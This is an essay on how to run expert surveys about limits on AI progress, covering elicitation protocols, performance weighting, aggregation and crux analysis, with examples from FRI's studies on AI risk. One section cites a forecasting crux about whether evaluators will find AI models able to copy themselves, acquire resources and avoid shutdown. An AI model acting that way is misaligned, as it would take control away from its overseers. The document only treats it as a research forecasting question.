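People with little statistical training may find it easier to distribute 20 counters, each representing a 5% chance, over a row of boxes that stand for ranges of values. The drawback for quantities like training compute is that the choice of ranges suggests what the organisers consider plausible.

Some answers need a follow-up. An expert might answer question 4 with 0% for both the 5th percentile and the median because she thinks no more chips are for sale. Taken literally, her answer implies at least a 45% chance of exactly zero. She may believe that, but the usual methods for combining ranges can't handle it. The organisers should ask separately for the probability of zero, and then for a range assuming the answer is above zero.

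Upper and lower bounds on the probability of a single event have no clear meaning. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for them, because this may prompt the expert to consider reasons for and against, but they would use only the best estimate in calculations. They admit that nobody has properly tested whether asking for bounds helps. Nobody has properly tested training either, but a few practice questions with feedback take little effort and at least show the experts what the organisers want.

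### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

A protocol is the fixed sequence in which experts answer, learn what others think and revise. In common protocols, everyone answers alone first, so that a confident or famous colleague can't influence the whole group from the start.

In a Delphi survey, the organisers collect anonymous answers and send each expert a summary of how the group answered. The experts, who never talk to each other, can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until they roughly agree. This is cheap because it works by email, needs no facilitator and can include many people. But every round takes time and loses some participants, and studies have defined agreement as anything from 51% to 80% of the group. The European Food Safety Authority uses a version that doesn't require a definition of agreement, because it fixes the number of rounds and averages the final answers.

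Delphi answers usually converge, but this doesn't show that they have become more accurate. People may move towards the middle because they dislike standing apart from the group. Two experts may also understand "training compute" differently and never find out.

The IDEA protocol adds a discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out these steps:

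- The organisers recruit a varied group.
- Each expert studies the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
- Everyone sees the anonymous estimates of the whole group.
- A facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons behind them.
- Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically.

The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that some experts lacked and to reveal questions they understood differently, and the experts don't have to agree.

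*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) describes a test in which 76 people, randomly assigned to eight groups, worked remotely to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef whose outcomes later became known. Summarising this and similar work, Hanea and colleagues report that discussion usually improves the group's judgement and can improve individual judgements. Experts also tend to stay close to their first estimates unless they hear a good reason to change, so discussion doesn't seem to merely make them conform.

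IDEA costs more than Delphi because someone has to convene the group and lead the discussion. Its developers wanted to keep these steps affordable. Conservation projects can rarely pay for in-person meetings or a trained facilitator (Methods Blog, *Who to Trust?*, 2018).

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements and a discussion, but it ends with a single distribution that the whole group accepts. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The method suits a decision maker who needs one answer that the experts support.

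SHELF is expensive, because the experts should preferably meet in person and the facilitator needs experience. There is also very little evidence that it is accurate. Hanea and colleagues know of one study that checked its results against the truth, in which three experts' group judgement was better than each of their initial estimates. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final range too narrow, which is a serious drawback when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

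### Cooke's classical model

The statistician Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, uses test questions to decide how much weight to give each expert. The experts don't need to confer. They give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the test questions and the questions of interest, and the analyst scores their answers to the test questions in two ways.

The calibration score measures how well an expert's stated probabilities match what happened. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With M test questions, the analyst calculates:

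**mismatch = 2 × M × Σ s × ln(s / p)**

Here, s is the actual share of true answers in an interval, p is the expected share, and Σ means the sum over all four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. Analysts calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score rewards narrow ranges:

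**information = Σ p × ln(p / r)**

The analyst first chooses a range of plausible values, usually slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers. r is the fraction of that range that each interval covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 35 and 65 has an information score of 0.27, and one who answers 5, 15 and 25 has a score of 1.22.

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, and the analyst can give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. This is how three experts would fare after ten test questions, without a cut-off:

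| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 67% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 32% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.22 | 1% |

Expert C's ranges are a third as wide as the others', but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, while information scores can differ only by a factor of a few, so an expert can't gain much weight just by giving narrow ranges.

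The difference between A and B is less meaningful. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts with these calibration scores who gave identical ranges. They differed only in four medians, which the lower-scoring expert got exactly right. The method counts a true answer equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, which made that expert look unbalanced. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated, but A still gets twice B's weight in the table.

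This method has more evidence behind it than the other three. Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of 33 studies. In a stricter comparison, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the test questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies. Their ranges were much more informative but slightly less well calibrated.

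Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were all luck, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5% of shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It ranked that high in 20 studies, so some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty.

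The exact weights are much less reliable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When the researchers calculated weights from different sets of 13 of these questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. The data are public, but Cooke developed the method, so more tests by people with no stake in it would be useful.

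### Test questions about AI bottlenecks

Performance weights help only if skill on the test questions predicts skill on the real ones. The test questions should therefore come from the same field, have the same format and require judgement rather than memory. Questions about the near future are best, since nobody can look up the answers. Here are some examples:

| Limit | Test question | Who finds the answer |
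|---|---|---|
| Money | How much capital expenditure will Amazon report for the current quarter? | Anyone, from the next results |
| Money | By what percentage will the rental price of an Nvidia H100 change in the next 60 days? | The organisers, from a price index named in advance |
| Data | Of 1,000 random pages in the next release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, how many will be from sites that ask AI crawlers to stay away? | The organisers, by counting |
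| Data | How much higher is the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model after eight passes over 5 billion tokens than after one pass over 40 billion? | The organisers, by training both models |
| Methods | How many points above the current record will the best model released next quarter score on the ECI? | Anyone, from Epoch AI |
| Methods | By what factor does removing one named technique increase the compute a small model needs to reach a given loss? | A partner laboratory, from unpublished results |

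Training the two small models would cost about $1,100 at the rental price used earlier, so even an academic group could afford it.

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions, which would allow five for each limit. With the 13 answers in the model questionnaire, that makes 28. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions is a reasonable number for one day, so two sessions would be safer. If the answers to some test questions already exist, experts should answer those questions on a video call with the facilitator so that they can't look up the answers.

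These test questions can all be answered within a few months, but the main survey questions are about 2028 and 2029. Someone who is good at predicting next quarter's spending may be no better than others at predicting whether investors will lose interest in two years. No choice of test questions can completely solve this, so the organisers should publish the result with equal weights alongside the weighted one.

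### Which protocol to choose

No large experiment has compared these protocols, and Soares and colleagues found little to no evidence for choosing one over another. The choice therefore depends mostly on the purpose, the budget and whether the experts can talk to each other:

| Protocol | Best suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Many experts in different places | Several rounds, with people dropping out |
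| IDEA | Questions that people may understand differently | A facilitator and two rounds of answers |
| SHELF | A decision maker who needs one agreed answer | An experienced facilitator and a meeting |
| Cooke | Experts who can't share their reasons | Writing test questions, and an analyst trained in statistics |

For most surveys on AI bottlenecks, IDEA with Cooke's test questions is probably the best choice. The discussion should reveal whether a data specialist and a finance analyst mean the same thing by "limit", and the test questions show whose ranges are too narrow. If employees of frontier AI companies can't join a discussion even under pseudonyms, the organisers can interview them separately and use Cooke's method alone.

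### Combining ranges

Cooke and colleagues call it a common and rather severe mistake to combine experts' ranges by averaging their lower bounds, medians and upper bounds. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6. That range is as narrow as either expert's and contains only values that both consider very unlikely.

The better method is to average probabilities. For each possible value, the analyst averages the probabilities that the experts give to the true value being lower, weighting the experts equally or by performance. The combined range then runs from about 0 to 11, which reflects the experts' disagreement.

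How experts' distributions are combined matters even for someone who only wants a single best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across the 49 studies, averaging medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from taking the median of the equally weighted combined distribution.

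### Combining probabilities

Suppose three experts put the probability of a slowdown at 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 28%. Another way to combine their answers is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27 / 1.27, or 21%.

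The geometric mean of odds is the better choice when the experts are weighing the same kind of evidence and differ mainly because of random errors of judgement. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone learns something that doubles the odds of a slowdown, the combined probability becomes 35%, whether the experts update their answers before the analyst combines them or the analyst updates the combined figure. The ordinary mean gives 39% in the first case and 44% in the second.

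One extreme answer can dominate the geometric mean. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the geometric mean would fall from 21% to 7%, while the ordinary mean would fall only from 28% to 27%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answer.

The ordinary mean is therefore safer if some experts may have answered carelessly, or if they hold rival theories and only one can be right. If you think all three experts are equally likely to have the right theory, your own probability should be 28%. The mean also works better for questions with several possible outcomes, such as which limit will take effect first, because the averaged probabilities still add up to 100%, whereas those combined using the geometric mean of odds generally don't.

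The organisers should choose the rule before they see any answers, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the result they expected. They also shouldn't apply Cooke's weights to these probabilities if the test questions asked for ranges. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that someone good at one kind of judgement will be good at the other.

Any combined figure can hide a split among experts. If three experts say 5% and three say 60%, the mean is 32.5%, which is far from what any of them believes. Six experts who all answer between 30% and 35% could give the same mean, but they agree that the outcome is quite uncertain. In the split panel, at least three people are badly wrong, and finding out which three would change the forecast a lot. A report should therefore show every individual answer next to the combined figure. When experts belong to clearly different schools of thought,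 it may be better not to combine their answers at all.

### Signs of a failed survey

Many problems become visible while there is still time to correct them, especially if the organisers look at the first answers before the discussion:

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the people who accept come from one profession or one side of the debate | Recruit more from the missing groups. If that fails, describe the result as the view of that group, not of "experts" |
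| Many answers are exactly 0%, 50% or 100% | Ask those experts what they meant, and give them more practice questions |
| Written reasons show that people understood a question differently | Rewrite it and collect new answers before the final round |
| An expert's conditional probabilities don't fit the overall one | Show the expert the arithmetic and ask for corrected answers |
| After the discussion, almost everyone gives the same number as the most senior member | Publish the first-round answers too, and hold the next discussion under pseudonyms |
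| Most true answers to the test questions fall outside the experts' ranges | Don't present the panel's ranges as 90% ranges. Publish the test results with them |
| The weights change completely when the analyst leaves out one test question | Use equal weights |
| The result depends on whether people with a financial interest are included | Publish both versions |
| The condition in a question never comes true, or its data source disappears | Leave the question unscored, or let the judges named in advance decide |

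## Finding where experts disagree and why

Suppose that at the end of a well-run panel, some members still put the chance of a slowdown at 70% and others at 20%. To decide what to investigate next, we need to find the cruxes, which are the questions whose answers would noticeably change someone's forecast.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Experts sometimes seem to disagree only because they use the same words for different things. Suppose one expert gives a 70% chance that developers will "run out of data" by 2029, and another gives 20%. The first may be thinking of text on the web, and the second of any data that would improve a model. The organisers can ask both to write down what they would have to see in 2029 to admit they were wrong, and then have both answer under each definition. If the first expert says 70% for web text and 25% for all useful data, and the second says 65% and 20%,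 they differ by only 5 points under either definition.

Experts can also disagree because they rely on different facts. Someone who has read that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is $70 billion will expect it to buy more compute than someone who has read $50 billion. If 55% of revenue goes to compute, the difference is $11 billion a year. Sharing evidence between rounds should reveal such disagreements, because the experts' answers will move closer together once they have seen both figures and their sources. But some experts may move only to conform, as in a Delphi survey. To tell which is happening, the organisers can send half the panel only the evidence and the other half the evidence plus everyone's estimates. If both halves converge equally, the evidence was probably responsible.

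Two experts who agree on the facts may still have different causal models. Both might expect developers to have little compute for experiments in 2028, but one thinks researchers will make up for it by choosing experiments more carefully, while the other thinks the search for better methods will nearly stop. The organisers can identify this difference with conditional questions, asking how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow if compute for experiments is scarce, and how fast if it isn't. If the experts find the shortage equally likely but give different answers to these questions, they disagree about its effects.

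The hardest kind of disagreement to detect is over how much weight to give past trends and detailed mechanisms. One expert notes that efficiency has roughly tripled every year for a decade and expects this to continue. Another thinks most of the gain came from two innovations that depend on growing compute, and so expects a slowdown. Sharing evidence does little here, because both experts already have it. The dispute between Davidson and Reed over data is partly of this kind.

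The organisers can look for it by coding the experts' written reasons, which means sorting them into categories such as "trend", "mechanism" and "comparison with another technology". Two people should do this separately, without seeing the forecasts, and then check how often they agree:

**agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If there are only two categories and each reader puts 60% of the reasons under "trend", they would agree on 52% by chance. Agreement on 85% then gives a score of 0.69, which is decent. A language model can provide a cheap extra reading. Field and colleagues had Claude sort their interviewees' positions on some questions, one transcript at a time, and let it answer "unsure". A person should still check a sample, since a model may misread unusual arguments the same way every time.

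It's best to settle meanings first. If two experts understand "slowdown" differently, their conditional forecasts can't be compared either.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has studied a much wider disagreement, about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In an earlier FRI tournament, specialists spent four months debating superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

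FRI then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030.

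This produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and developed the most promising into four questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

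By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, the two sides' medians were 32% and 1%. When they asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. But they changed both the outcomes and the period, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The strict definition of catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, was probably not the main cause, because the two sides were also far apart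 on the 60% question. Misunderstanding probably wasn't either, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The best crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is how it would affect one sceptic and one concerned participant, the pair for whom its effect was typical:

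| | Sceptic's risk forecast | Concerned participant's | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Evaluators don't find them | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 15% and the other participant put it at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, so learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement by only about 1 point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, rather than the 4.5% calculated from these figures, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it does in percentage points.

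Participants also considered how their forecasts of a catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would consider a catastrophe more likely, eight would consider it less likely, and four would not change their forecast. Their causal models clearly differed, as some thought such growth would show that people can control very capable AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become capable enough to be dangerous. Learning whether this growth had occurred would, on average, move the two sides' forecasts further apart.

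Sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to doubt long chains of theoretical reasoning, which the concerned participants gave more weight. For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interviews can produce better cruxes. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might happen on the way to a final outcome. Each branch shows how the forecast of that outcome would change.

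The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, usually 2030, and would raise this probability the most if it happened. The interviewee suggested several events, chose the best one and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. The researchers repeated these steps for two later dates. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

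McCaslin and colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters forecast all of them, spending about a minute on each. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, scoring each by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

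This is promising, but even the best question removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty. All eight superforecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent. The one-minute forecasts were also a poor filter. The researchers kept one random question from the bottom half as a check, and experts later gave it the second-highest score of all the questions for 2030.

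The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events. Someone interviewing experts about bottlenecks should expect the same, and might ask for events with at least a 20% or 30% chance of happening.

### Applying these methods to bottlenecks

The procedure needs little change for a survey on bottlenecks. A data specialist and a finance analyst can summarise each other's views on a call as well as two people who disagree about extinction can. Popular indicators are also worth testing before they are used. In the adversarial collaboration, many participants expected near-term economic growth to be an important indicator, but the median participant on each side would not have changed their risk forecast if American growth had averaged 4% until 2030.

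The low percentages probably don't transfer to a survey on bottlenecks. FRI's cruxes had to be settled by 2030, while the outcome could occur as late as 2100. A survey on bottlenecks might ask about a slowdown in 2029 and use cruxes that are settled in 2027 or 2028, which leaves much less time for other events to change the outcome. The sceptics' forecasts were also so close to zero that they were unlikely to rise much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. Forecasts of a slowdown are typically well above zero, so a good crux could explain much more of the disagreement, though nobody seems to have measured this.

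The cruxes need rethinking for a survey on bottlenecks. One FRI question asked whether corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030. If it did, the median concerned participant would lower their risk forecast to 10%. In a bottleneck survey, that fall would be almost the same thing as the slowdown experts were trying to predict, so it would get a high score without explaining anything. A useful crux has to be settled before the final question and be a possible cause of the outcome rather than another description of it.

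FRI also chose people whose forecasts were far apart. With three possible limits, experts can agree on the overall chance of a slowdown for incompatible reasons. One may give a slowdown a 50% chance because she expects investors to lose patience, and another may give the same answer because he expects data to run short. Organisers who only pair the highest and lowest forecasters would miss this disagreement, so they should compare everyone's conditional answers.

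Secrecy can also hide why experts disagree. If a researcher can't reveal how well synthetic data works at full scale, they may seem to have a different causal model from other experts when they actually have different information.

### Splitting a disagreement into parts

Here is an invented example with two experts. The crux is that synthetic data and RL environments fail to replace scarce human data. The final question is whether AI progress will slow down:

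| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the replacements fail | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a slowdown if they fail | 80% | 65% |
| Chance of a slowdown if they work | 30% | 15% |
| Overall chance of a slowdown | 70% | 20% |

A's overall figure is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, and B's is 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15%. To find out how much of the 50-point gap comes from the crux, we give B only A's belief that the replacements will fail and leave B's other answers alone. B's forecast becomes 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 15%, or 55%. The crux therefore accounts for 35 of the 50 points. As a formula:

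**points from the crux = (A's belief in it − B's belief in it) × (B's forecast if true − B's forecast if false)**

We can also replace A's belief about the crux with B's, which lowers A's forecast from 70% to 35%. The change is again 35 points because both experts think the crux would change the chance of a slowdown by 50 points. When experts disagree about the size of that effect, the two replacements give different results, and it is better to report both.

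The other 15 points remain whether or not the replacements fail, so something else must explain them. An interviewer could ask A why there would still be a 30% chance of a slowdown if the replacements worked. If A mentions funding, the next crux should be about money.

Experts don't always divide a problem in the same way. B, for example, may never have thought about slowdowns in terms of data. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into another person's breakdown of the question. If B does this with A's breakdown and gets 35% instead of B's original 20%, B's views are inconsistent, and working out why may teach B more than arguing with A.

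### Ranking cruxes

The same calculation can rank several cruxes. In this table, each group of three figures gives the chance that the crux is true, then the chance of a slowdown if it is true and if it is false:

| Crux | Expert A | Expert B | Points of the gap | Uncertainty removed for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data and RL environments fail to replace human data | 80, 80, 30 | 10, 65, 15 | 35 | 14%, 11% |
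| Cloud companies invest less in 2028 than in 2027 | 50, 85, 55 | 30, 34, 14 | 4 to 6 | 9%, 5% |
| Efficiency grows less than fourfold in two years | 40, 85, 60 | 40, 35, 10 | 0 | 6%, 9% |
| A US appeals court requires permission to train on published text | 60, 72, 67 | 20, 24, 19 | 2 | under 1% for both |

A and B disagree strongly about the court ruling, but neither thinks it would matter much, so arguing about it would waste their time. The efficiency question matters to both, but they give slow growth the same probability, so it explains none of the gap between them. A company planning its research should still want to know the answer to the efficiency question.

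The last column is FRI's "value of information", expressed as a percentage of the maximum. It measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If p is someone's probability of a slowdown, their uncertainty is:

**H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)**

This measure of uncertainty is zero when the person is certain and highest at 50%. A's current forecast is 70%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.61. If the replacements fail, A's forecast rises to 80% and the uncertainty falls to 0.50. If they work, the forecast drops to 30% and the uncertainty is still 0.61. A thinks failure is four times as likely as success, so the expected uncertainty is 0.52, which is 14% lower than now.

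FRI's other score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people's views would be once they knew the answer to a crux. A and B are 50 points apart now, and would be 15 points apart whichever way the data crux turned out. Some cruxes have a negative score because the answer would move people further apart, as with the question about economic growth in FRI's study.

The points for different cruxes can't simply be added up. If cloud companies cut investment because synthetic data had failed, for example, the two cruxes would partly explain the same points. To deal with this, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events. Because this takes a lot of work, most surveys should do it only for the two or three best cruxes.

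### Finding observations that would settle a crux

There will be no announcement that synthetic data has failed, so the organisers need observations that are much more likely if it fails than if it works. Both experts should agree beforehand on how likely each observation is in either case.

One candidate comes from Yu and Xiong's experiments, in which the advantage of rewriting scarce text over repeating it shrank to 3.4-fold at 2 billion parameters. A laboratory could repeat the test with 20 billion parameters and see whether the advantage falls below 2. Suppose A and B agree that this has a 70% chance if the replacements are going to fail and a 20% chance if they are going to work. Such a result would multiply the odds of failure by 3.5, and any other result would multiply them by 0.375:

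| | A's slowdown forecast | B's slowdown forecast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Advantage below 2 | 77% | 29% | 48 |
| Advantage of 2 or more | 60% | 17% | 43 |

A fairly good test removes only 2 to 7 points of the disagreement, even though the crux accounts for 35. This may help explain why FRI's best questions did so little to reduce disagreement. If three independent tests of this quality all favored the same side, the gap would shrink to about 23 points. The other two tests should cover RL environments, for instance by checking whether training on some programs helps a model use programs it has never seen.

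A crux needs an exact threshold. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people may interpret a vague crux according to what they already believe. If they are told that "synthetic data disappointed", A might imagine that it failed completely, while B might imagine that it was slightly worse than advertised.

### Objections

People often don't know why they believe something, so the reasons they give may not be the real ones. FRI's results make this a serious worry. Weeks of careful argument did little to change participants' views, and each side's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably meant that people they trust would do so only in response to surprising evidence, which would be reasonable. But they can't rule out that participants just follow their peers.

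Conditional forecasts can partly check whether an expert's stated reason is her main one. If she writes three paragraphs about running out of training text, but her forecast changes by only 2 points when she assumes there is plenty, text is probably not her main reason. However, her conditional forecasts are also self-reported. A better test is to wait until a crux is settled and see whether she changes her forecast as she said she would. FRI will have to wait until 2030 to do this for many of its questions, but a survey on bottlenecks can include a few cruxes that will be settled within six months.

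Another objection is that experts may have no stable conditional beliefs and make up a number when asked. Participants in the adversarial collaboration answered the METR question twice with slightly different wording, first quickly and then at length. The median sceptic's risk forecast if evaluators found dangerous abilities rose from 0.25% to 1%. The median concerned participant's estimate of the chance that evaluators would find such abilities fell from 40% to 25%. Some participants may have learned something in between, but these are large changes. Even so, both versions ranked among the best cruxes for reducing disagreement between the two sides, so the question's ranking was more stable than the forecasts it was based on.

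In the A and B example, the least reliable answer is B's 65% chance of a slowdown if the replacements fail. B gives that failure only a 10% chance, so has had little reason to think about what would follow. If B had said 40% instead, B's overall forecast would fall only from 20% to 17.5%, but giving B A's belief about the replacements would explain 17.5 points of the gap between their forecasts instead of 35. The organisers should spend most of their follow-up time on answers about situations the expert thinks unlikely, and ask those questions again a week or two later.

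They should also ask experts directly what they would forecast if the crux were false. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this from the other answers, which can turn a rounding error into a large mistake. If A says 72% overall instead of 70%, the implied chance of a slowdown if the replacements work rises from 30% to 40%.

CSET makes a more basic criticism in a paper on AI risk, arguing that a single probability may be the wrong tool because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, not randomness. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. An expert who is similarly unsure about a conditional forecast can give a low and a high value, and the organisers can check whether the crux keeps its rank with both.

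Finally, small panels can exaggerate differences. Suppose eight experts hold the same view, but their answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest and lowest answers will still be about 28 points apart on average, and if an interviewer asks those two experts why they disagree, they will give reasons. One person can also decide a ranking. In the conditional trees study, the 2030 question that scored highest with both groups owed much of its score to one person's strong opinion. And when researchers test 33 questions on 22 people, the highest score is probably due in part to chance.

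These studies are meant to explain why particular people disagree, so they don't need a representative sample. But before anyone claims that experts in general disagree for the same reasons, a new and larger group should answer the questions about the best cruxes. For three cruxes, each person would need to give only ten probabilities.
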